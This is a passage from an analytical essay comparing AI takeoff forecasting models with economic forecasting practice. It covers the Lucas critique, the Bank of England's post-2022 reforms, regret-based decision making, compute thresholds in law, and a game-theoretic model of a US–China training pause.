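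Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found in 2010 that a standard DSGE model had forecast about as well as Federal Reserve staff in the calm years before the crisis, and that both had forecast badly. They pointed out that poor forecasts don't necessarily count against the model, because a good central bank counteracts the changes in inflation it can foresee, leaving only those nobody could predict. If a takeoff model's forecasts alarmed governments into acting, the model might also have a poor forecasting record.

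The crisis started a long quarrel. In 2010 Ricardo Caballero of MIT accused macroeconomics of a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from Friedrich Hayek's Nobel lecture. He thought economists at the core of the field had confused precision about their models with precision about the world, much as people do in Thompson and Smith's model-land. He wanted them to explore more widely, since others at its edges had already studied panics and bubbles.

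In 2016 Paul Romer, later a Nobel laureate, argued more harshly that macroeconomics had been going backwards for more than three decades. Its models attributed booms and slumps to shocks nobody could observe, such as a sudden loss of technology. They also had too many parameters for the data to determine, so modellers supplied starting beliefs about the values, and those beliefs could decide the results. Romer thought this brought back Sims's problem in a form readers were less likely to notice.

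Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt replied in 2018 that economists can't experiment on whole economies and need models to compare untried policies. They said modellers had given finance a small role because few post-war recessions in America or Europe seemed to begin there. Marco Del Negro and two colleagues had already offered some evidence that such models could be useful. When they gave data on financial stress from late 2008 to a DSGE model with a financial sector, of a kind that existed before the crisis, it predicted a sharp fall in output and a modest fall in inflation. The panic had started by then, so the model succeeded as a conditional projection but didn't provide early warning.

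### Different models for different jobs

Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, proposed in 2018 that economists stop looking for one model to do everything. He described five kinds of model, each to be judged by its own test.

| Kind of model | Purpose | What to judge it by |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | To make a deep theoretical point | Whether the point is clear and important |
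| Core (DSGE) | To give researchers a shared structure for studying distortions | Whether it helps them compare and combine ideas |
| Policy | To trace the effects of shocks and policies | Fit to actual behaviour, with enough theory to follow cause and effect |
| Toy | To give a quick first answer or teach an idea | Simplicity and insight |
| Forecasting | To predict | Accuracy alone |

Under this scheme, extrapolations of METR's time horizons are forecasts, and accuracy should be their only test. Jones's equation for research is closer to a toy model, and GATE is closer to a core model. The AI Futures Model is harder to place because its makers use it both to predict dates and to explain why progress speeds up.

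Even under Blanchard's division, a policy model has to be checked against data. It doesn't have to predict wars or pandemics, but its makers still have to show that people respond to changes in taxes or interest rates roughly as the model implies. Hardly anyone has checked takeoff models in this way, partly because governments have made few large changes to AI policy.

### What the Bank of England changed

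UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecast. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to find out what was wrong. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) made 12 recommendations, and the Bank accepted them all.

The Bank of England's fan chart showed the most likely path for inflation, surrounded by bands that represented other outcomes and widened with time. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reported that Bernanke's review said fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", attracted little public attention and "should be eliminated". Bernanke also wanted the Bank to de-emphasise its central forecast and regularly publish alternative scenarios. King's College London's *A new e-book collects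 leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review* reported that economists who follow the Bank gave the scenarios qualified support but had mixed feelings about losing the fan chart.

The central forecast took future interest rates from financial markets, although the Bank's own committee sets the rate. If the forecast showed inflation falling below the 2% target in three years, traders could infer that the committee thought the rates markets expected were too high. They might then expect lower rates, which would change the next forecast. Alan Taylor, who sits on the committee, calls this a "convoluted fixed-point problem" in *Central reservations* (2026). He would prefer the Bank to use an interest-rate path from a model, as Sweden's central bank does.

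To see how much of the 2022 error came from bad inputs, Bank of England staff reran the old forecast with the energy prices that actually occurred. Climate scientists tested their old projections the same way. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half the error to energy and most of the rest to other global factors. But these factors don't fully explain why inflation then stayed high. After 2022 the Bank's forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low.

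Over the past decade, the Bank of England's forecasts were at least as good as those from simple statistical models, outside economists, or COMPASS, its main DSGE model, run without human judgement. However, *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) shows that the Bank reacted too slowly to a run of growing errors in the same direction, which contained enough information to correct the trend.

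Behaviour had also changed. When inflation is low, people pay little attention to it, and wages make up for only part of it. The Economics Observatory describes forecasts that assumed wages would make up for 80% of price rises in both 2022 and 2023, but the actual figures were 90% and 60%. A parameter that varies with inflation is hard for a central bank to rely on, because the bank's policies are meant to change inflation.

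The Bank used to call its published forecasts the committee's best collective judgement. It now describes them as "reasonable baselines" that most of the committee accepts, and judges them less by their accuracy than by whether they help the committee form a view, discuss it and explain its decision. The Bank had an obvious motive for changing the test, because it had just missed inflation by eight points. However, it also published the evaluation and the code behind it, so outsiders can still judge the forecasts by their accuracy.

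Energy prices jumped again in 2026 because of the conflict in the Middle East. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April had no central forecast, only three scenarios:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | Follow futures markets | Similar peak, slower fall | Much higher for a long time |
| Knock-on effects on wages and other prices | None | Modest | Strong |
| Peak inflation | A little over 3.5% | A little over 3.5% | Over 6% |
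| Inflation after three years | A little below 2% | Close to 2% | About 2.5% |

Taylor objected that the scenarios changed energy prices and wage behaviour together, so readers couldn't separate their effects. He plotted all nine combinations and found that energy accounts for most of the difference in the first year, while wage behaviour matters more in the second and third. He also thinks every scenario is a departure from some central case, whether or not the Bank publishes that case. In his words, "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." Bank staff had in fact judged the energy prices in scenario C to be near the 95th percentile of what options markets implied.

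In July the Bank of England returned to a central forecast, along with a milder scenario and an adverse one. The central forecast was for inflation of 3.2% at the end of the year, according to Scotiabank (2026), but inflation had already reached 3.5% by September. In November, after energy prices had risen further, staff expected inflation of around 5% by mid-2027, and the committee raised its interest rate from 3.75% to 4% (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Report*, 2026).

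April's scenarios covered that peak, while July's central forecast missed it. But a range from 3.5% to 6% is easier to hit than a single number, and the committee had warned in July that the risks were "tilted to the upside" (Bank of England, *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%*, 2026). Scenarios and a central forecast seem to work better together for a committee that votes on one interest rate every few weeks.

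### Trends that are really decisions

The steady growth of training compute reflects what a few companies decided to spend, given the revenue they expected, the rivals they feared and the rules they faced. It could change if those conditions did. In GATE, investment responds to expected returns, but anyone who uses Davidson's model or the AI Futures Model to simulate a new tax or licence has to guess how companies would react.

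Suppose a modeller represents a one-year pause in training by holding training compute flat for a year and then resuming the old trend. If companies expect the pause to end on time, they have good reason to keep buying chips, which last for years, and to start a much larger run on the day it ends. Training compute would then grow faster than the old trend after the pause. If they expect repeated extensions, they may cancel their data centres, and growth would be slower. As with the tax credit, the effect depends on how long people expect the policy to last.

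Companies could also move idle training chips to experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power of 0.45. If experiments already use 90% of a company's research and development compute, which is You's estimate for OpenAI, moving the rest to them would speed up software progress by only 5%. If experiments use a quarter, as Whitfill and Wu's assumption implies, the speed-up would be 87%. A model that kept algorithmic progress at its historical rate would leave out this effect. It would also leave out any slowdown from having fewer very large runs, which some algorithms need for development and testing.

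An investment boom also changes parameters. When every company wants chips and researchers at once, both become more expensive, so doubling spending less than doubles the research. The new researchers may also duplicate one another's work more often.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. For example, if a law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, developers have a reason to get the same capability with less compute. That would speed up algorithmic progress and make the threshold a worse guide to what a model can do.

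### Timelines that affect the race

AI companies and governments can react to published timelines, as traders reacted to the Bank's forecasts. Yudkowsky was trying to warn people about advanced AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in building it and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Neither case shows how much a model's dates change anyone's spending, which nobody seems to have measured.

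An invented example shows what such a reaction would do. Say effective compute has six orders of magnitude to go, and companies raise it faster the closer they believe the target to be:

years to target = 6 / (1 − 0.025 × years forecast)

If a modeller forecasts ten years, companies hurry and get there in eight. If the modeller then forecasts eight, they get there in seven and a half. With further revisions, the forecast settles at about seven years and four months, which comes true. A forecast of about 32 years and eight months would also come true, because companies that believed it would hardly hurry. The modeller could not find either date without accounting for how companies react to the forecast.

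Suppose that governments impose limits whenever the published forecast is less than ten years, and that the target takes 15 years with limits and eight without. A forecast below ten years then leads to 15, and a forecast of ten or more leads to eight, so no published forecast can be right. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast and the outcome stays within bounds. A government that acts at a threshold breaks the first condition. The conditional forecast of eight years without limits and 15 with them is still correct, and it is more useful to the government.

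### Which parameters would stay put

Lucas's distinction between β and expected inflation suggests how to sort the inputs of a takeoff model. The more an input depends on physics, mathematics or what remains to be discovered, the more likely it is to stay the same when policy changes. The sorting below relies on judgement, since hardly any data exist from periods with different AI policies.

| Parameter | Stable under a new policy? | Why |
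|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to train a fixed design on fixed data | Yes | It is a property of the software |
| How quickly improvements get harder to find | Mostly | It depends on what is left to discover, though rules could push research in another direction |
| How easily research labour replaces compute | Mostly | It depends on how research works, but the estimates come from what companies chose to buy |
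| Compute needed to automate a given share of tasks | Partly | Developers train AI for the tasks that pay and that the law allows |
| Price of chips | No | It responds to demand, subsidies and export controls |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | No | It depends on staff, experiments and what developers are aiming for |
| Yearly growth in spending | No | It depends on expected profits, rivals and rules |
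| Delay before firms adopt AI | No | It depends on liability, licensing and wages |

Some models are therefore better suited to policy questions than others, even if they forecast no better. Cotra gave algorithmic progress a fixed rate, while Davidson tied it to research spending. If a government halved that spending, Cotra's rate would stay the same and Davidson's would fall. Davidson's estimate could still be wrong, but his model at least accounts for the change in spending.

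Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of a stable rule that people understand, but he had little hope of predicting responses to improvised decisions. A law that halts AI training whenever a named test finds a specified danger is such a rule. Companies would know what to plan for, and a modeller could ask them what they would do. If a government instead announced an emergency pause with no end date, companies would have to guess how long it would last, and the modeller would have to predict those guesses.

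## Making decisions with models that cannot forecast

A government deciding between a standing rule and an emergency pause, or a student choosing a career, has to decide before anyone knows how fast AI will develop. The makers and critics of takeoff models mostly agree that the models' dates are unreliable, but they disagree about what people should do as a result.

### Acting on a flawed model

titotal ended the critique of the *AI 2027* simulation with advice about how to live, which amounts to this argument:

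1. People should base important decisions only on models with a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to the evidence.
2. The timelines models have neither.
3. People should therefore choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty about AI, and avoid any that would go disastrously wrong if they were mistaken.

titotal doesn't object to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but had seen people make life decisions because of this one.

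The AI Futures Project accepts that the evidence is much weaker than in physics, and it also recommends robust plans. But it rejects the first premise, arguing that the alternative to modelling is intuition and that using both is better than using intuition alone. It compares *AI 2027* to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armed forces prepare for a war whose course nobody can predict.

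Eli Lifland adds that nobody can avoid assuming some timeline. Law school costs a lot up front and pays off over a career, so a student who enrols without thinking about AI is acting as if advanced AI were far away.

That is true, but the assumption is often very weak. Suppose a law degree costs $300,000 in fees and lost pay. It will add $1 million to the student's earnings unless AI makes it worthless first, which has a probability of *p*. Enrolling is worthwhile if:

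$1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) > $300,000

The student should enrol unless *p* is above 70%. Two people who put *p* at 10% and 50% disagree a great deal about AI but should make the same choice. If the degree added only $400,000, the threshold would be 25% and they should choose differently.

Nobody has tested the claim that models improve on intuition, so it is harder to assess. If METR's findings at Anthropic are right, Kokotajlo lost accuracy in December 2025 by trusting the model over his intuition. One case proves little, but it would show that relying on a model can make a good guess worse.

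titotal's advice has a gap too, because "extreme uncertainty" could mean many things. Lifland points out that it might mean giving each of the next thousand years an equal chance of bringing advanced AI, which leaves only a 0.5% chance for the next five. It might also mean giving some weight to the much shorter timelines of people who run AI companies. These lead to different plans. titotal also rules some futures out, and is confident that AI can't set off an explosion by improving software alone. That belief narrows the range of futures as a model would, but with no equations for anyone to check.

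A robust plan may not exist. If advanced AI is three years away, someone who wants to influence AI policy should probably start working with the current government now. If it is thirty years away, they might do better to spend a decade becoming an expert. Doing half of each could be a poor plan in both cases.

Doing nothing is also a decision. In 2023 Scott Alexander used the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for concluding that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen.

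### Choosing by regret

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, published a method for such problems in 2003. Analysts now call it robust decision making, and water agencies in the western United States have used it to plan for climate change.

A conventional analyst finds the most likely future and then the best policy for it. Lempert and his colleagues start with the policies. They run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different inputs, record where each policy fails, and look for what the failures have in common. They can then change a policy to remove its weakness and run the model again. To compare policies, they often use regret:

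regret = cost of the policy in a given future − cost of the best available policy in that future

The table applies this to three AI policies. The costs are invented and cover both harm from AI and benefits lost to regulation. Each cell gives the cost, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Fast takeoff (1 year) | Medium takeoff (5 years) | Slow takeoff (20 years) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
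| Wait for evidence of harm | 100 (80) | 30 (20) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Prepare: hire inspectors and pass a law that halts training if a named test finds danger | 50 (30) | 10 (0) | 5 (5) | 30 |
| Restrict training now | 20 (0) | 25 (15) | 40 (40) | 40 |

A government that wants to keep its largest possible regret small should prepare. It can reach that answer without any probabilities.

If a takeoff model supplies rough odds, the government can calculate the average regret instead:

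| Chance of fast, medium and slow takeoff | Wait | Prepare | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 9%, 90% | **2.6** | 4.8 | 37.4 |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 16 | **5.5** | 26 |
| 35%, 35%, 30% | 35 | **12** | 17.3 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 52 | 19 | **11** |

The forecasts in the middle two rows differ by a factor of 3.5 on the chance of a fast takeoff, but preparing is the best choice under both. Waiting is best only if the chance of a slow takeoff is above 80%. If medium and slow takeoffs are equally likely, restriction becomes best once the chance of a fast one passes about 45%. A modeller who can't say whether the chance of a fast takeoff is 10% or 35% can still help the government choose if there is good reason to think it is below 45%.

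The choice depends more on the cost of preparing in a fast takeoff, which is 50 in the table on the assumption that inspectors would find the danger and halt training in time. Preparing stops being the most robust policy once that cost passes 60. If takeoff were too fast for the inspectors, the cost might be 90. The largest regret from preparing would then be 70, and restriction would be the better choice. A compromise works badly in this situation, and better forecasts of when AI will arrive would not show whether inspectors could act in time. A government could learn more from a drill that measured how long they took to act.

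Regret is also a flawed guide because the largest regret can come from a barely possible future, so whoever decides which futures to include can determine the result. Rough probabilities help, if only to exclude far-fetched futures.

### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have already used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule that the federal government has since withdrawn. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using such a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. Regulators would then test those models before deciding what to require, and would update the threshold as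 the technology changed.

A regulator who sets a compute threshold needs to know how many models it will cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates this by first projecting the largest training run in each year from spending, hardware prices and the length of the run. It then assumes that the other models' compute will be distributed below the largest run roughly as it was from 2010 to 2024, and counts the models above the threshold. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so its size relative to a fixed threshold increases tenfold every 18 months.

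| Epoch AI's scenario | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI had to lower its investment assumptions in two of the scenarios because the first versions implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵. Both groups warned that a fixed threshold would cover more and more models. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold tied to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number.

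The first of Epoch AI's dates is less than a month away, but outsiders can't properly check the projection because most developers keep their training compute secret. In a list that ends around mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. When Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

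Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In the report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

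So the projections supported a higher threshold, but events have given a reason for a lower one. The conclusions differ because they serve different aims. A regulator that wants to cover the same number of models each year has to raise the threshold about as fast as training runs grow, which is 4.6-fold a year. A regulator that wants to cover the same level of capability has to lower it as fast as algorithms improve, which Epoch AI estimates at threefold a year. Starting from 10²⁶, the first rule gives a threshold of about 2 × 10²⁷ after two years, and the second gives about 10²⁵. The projections estimated how many models a threshold would cover, but not whether it would cover the dangerous ones.

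Compute-growth models are still useful for estimating the burden of a lower threshold. By Kumar and Manning's figures, lowering it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028. If developers only have to report covered models and let regulators test them, that may be a small burden to accept to avoid missing a dangerous one. The burden is greater if every covered model brings heavy duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the European Commission has been able to restrict access to models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

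Epoch AI notes that rules often fail to count the compute used for newer methods such as distillation and synthetic data. Other measures have gaps too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

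### Simulating a limit on computing power

A compute threshold only selects AI models for scrutiny. Some governments may want to slow AI down, and a takeoff model can in principle estimate how much a limit on computing power would slow it.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and that better algorithms also come from investment in compute. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in their model time horizons grow at a rate proportional to compute's growth rate. If compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

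The AI Futures Model can also simulate limits. Since August 2026 it has represented the leading company's training run explicitly, partly so that its developers can estimate the effect of policies that reduce available compute. Their forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so they serve as a clear baseline.

A government could reach very different conclusions about limiting compute depending on which of these two models it used. Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software feedback loop by assumption, so limits on compute are as effective as possible in their model. In the AI Futures Model, AI with better research taste can keep speeding up progress on the same chips, so limits may be less effective. A government that used only one of the models might not notice that its policy depended on the disputed question of whether AI labour can replace compute.

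### An agreement with a time limit

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a takeoff model to examine a pause agreed between two rival countries. Gan was responding to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and companies would train models only in audited data centres.

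Gan measures capability, *F*, from 0 for an automated coder to 1 for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leading country advances at this speed:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

*K* is the country's computing power, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it uses to make AI more capable. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the speed. φ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold between 0 and 1 as AI contributes more. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, and the second half takes only about three months.

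The following country has two sources of progress:

follower's speed = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader, and it closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower slows as it approaches. When its own research has a constant speed, the result is:

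catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here *u* is the contribution of copying divided by that of original research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, a six-month lead lasts twelve months.

Now suppose both countries pause. The gap between them stays the same, but each continues to install chips. If the follower starts a secret project at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it starts one year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it needs 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover such a project and respond.

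Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country caught cheating ends up in a race. Inspectors find a secret project at an average rate of *m* per month, and the follower needs *w* months to catch up. Cheating doesn't pay if:

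m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so *m* can't exceed 0.056. Together the two conditions require *w* to be at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9, and neither country then has enough reason to accept the monitoring the agreement needs.

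| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Countries need two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
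| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

These dates are not a sound basis for setting the length of a treaty. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and writes that no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control. The 18-month takeoff, six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. An agreement that meets the conditions also isn't very secure. At the lowest level of monitoring that removes the incentive to cheat, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, a government would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring at the start of the pause, over three times what the agreement is worth to it.

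The shrinking window is a stronger result. It appears in every version where the leader has any time to respond, because it depends only on the assumption that computing power keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's equations, a treaty that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the window from shrinking. Doubling the length of takeoff, which much of the modelling focuses on, moves the final date by less than a week if the follower's lead and catch-up times stay the same.

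That assumption could fail because computing power in the model grows at a fixed rate whatever the countries agree, while companies facing a five-year pause might buy fewer chips, as Lucas would have expected. It is also unclear what counts as success. If the follower cheated at the start and the leader waited until the end of a three-year pause, the leader would still be first to surpass human scientists. The 18.9 months therefore matter only if overtaking the leader brings some immediate advantage.

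Gan's estimates of risk depend even more on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can, a two-year pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% under racing to 7%. If the other country's project continues regardless, the chance of catastrophe with the same pause is 79%. A legislator who saw only the drop from 80% to 7% would think the model had shown that a pause works.

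The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) raised a more practical doubt, based on Anthropic's figures on training compute. It suggested that if frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, countries could train dangerous models in data centres too small for inspectors to monitor. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more. In Gan's model, the agreement holds for less time if the follower relies more on its own research. If that research is about twice as fast and the follower copies less, so that its initial speed is the same, the agreement holds only until month 8.

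### When a model has earned a place in a decision

Earlier cases suggest five conditions for using a model's result in a decision.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has tested the part of the model that the decision uses | The warming per unit of forcing in Hansen's 1988 climate projection | The function that turns compute into automated tasks |
| The policy changes something in the equations | Davidson's software progress, which slows if research spending falls | Cotra's fixed rate of algorithmic progress |
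| The result survives a change of equations | Near-complete automation of AI research by the early 2030s, in both Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model | The date in the original *AI 2027* simulation |
| The ranges allow for what nobody has studied | The IPCC's wider range for warming in 2100 | Cotra's single number for algorithmic progress |
| The stated assumptions reach the person deciding | The Bank of England's scenarios for energy prices | RCP8.5 as "business as usual" |

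These conditions should be applied more strictly when a decision is harder to reverse. The Bank of England can correct an interest rate within weeks, and a government can raise a carbon tax as its estimate of the damage rises, so both can act on a model that meets only some of the conditions. A five-year pause or a decision to let a race continue is much harder to undo.

Even then, a decision-maker can use one of a model's results without relying on the rest. Gan proposes that a long agreement require inspectors to detect cheating faster as the pause goes on. Because the response window shrinks as chips accumulate, negotiators can adopt that rule even if they give no weight to the model's figure of month 18.9.
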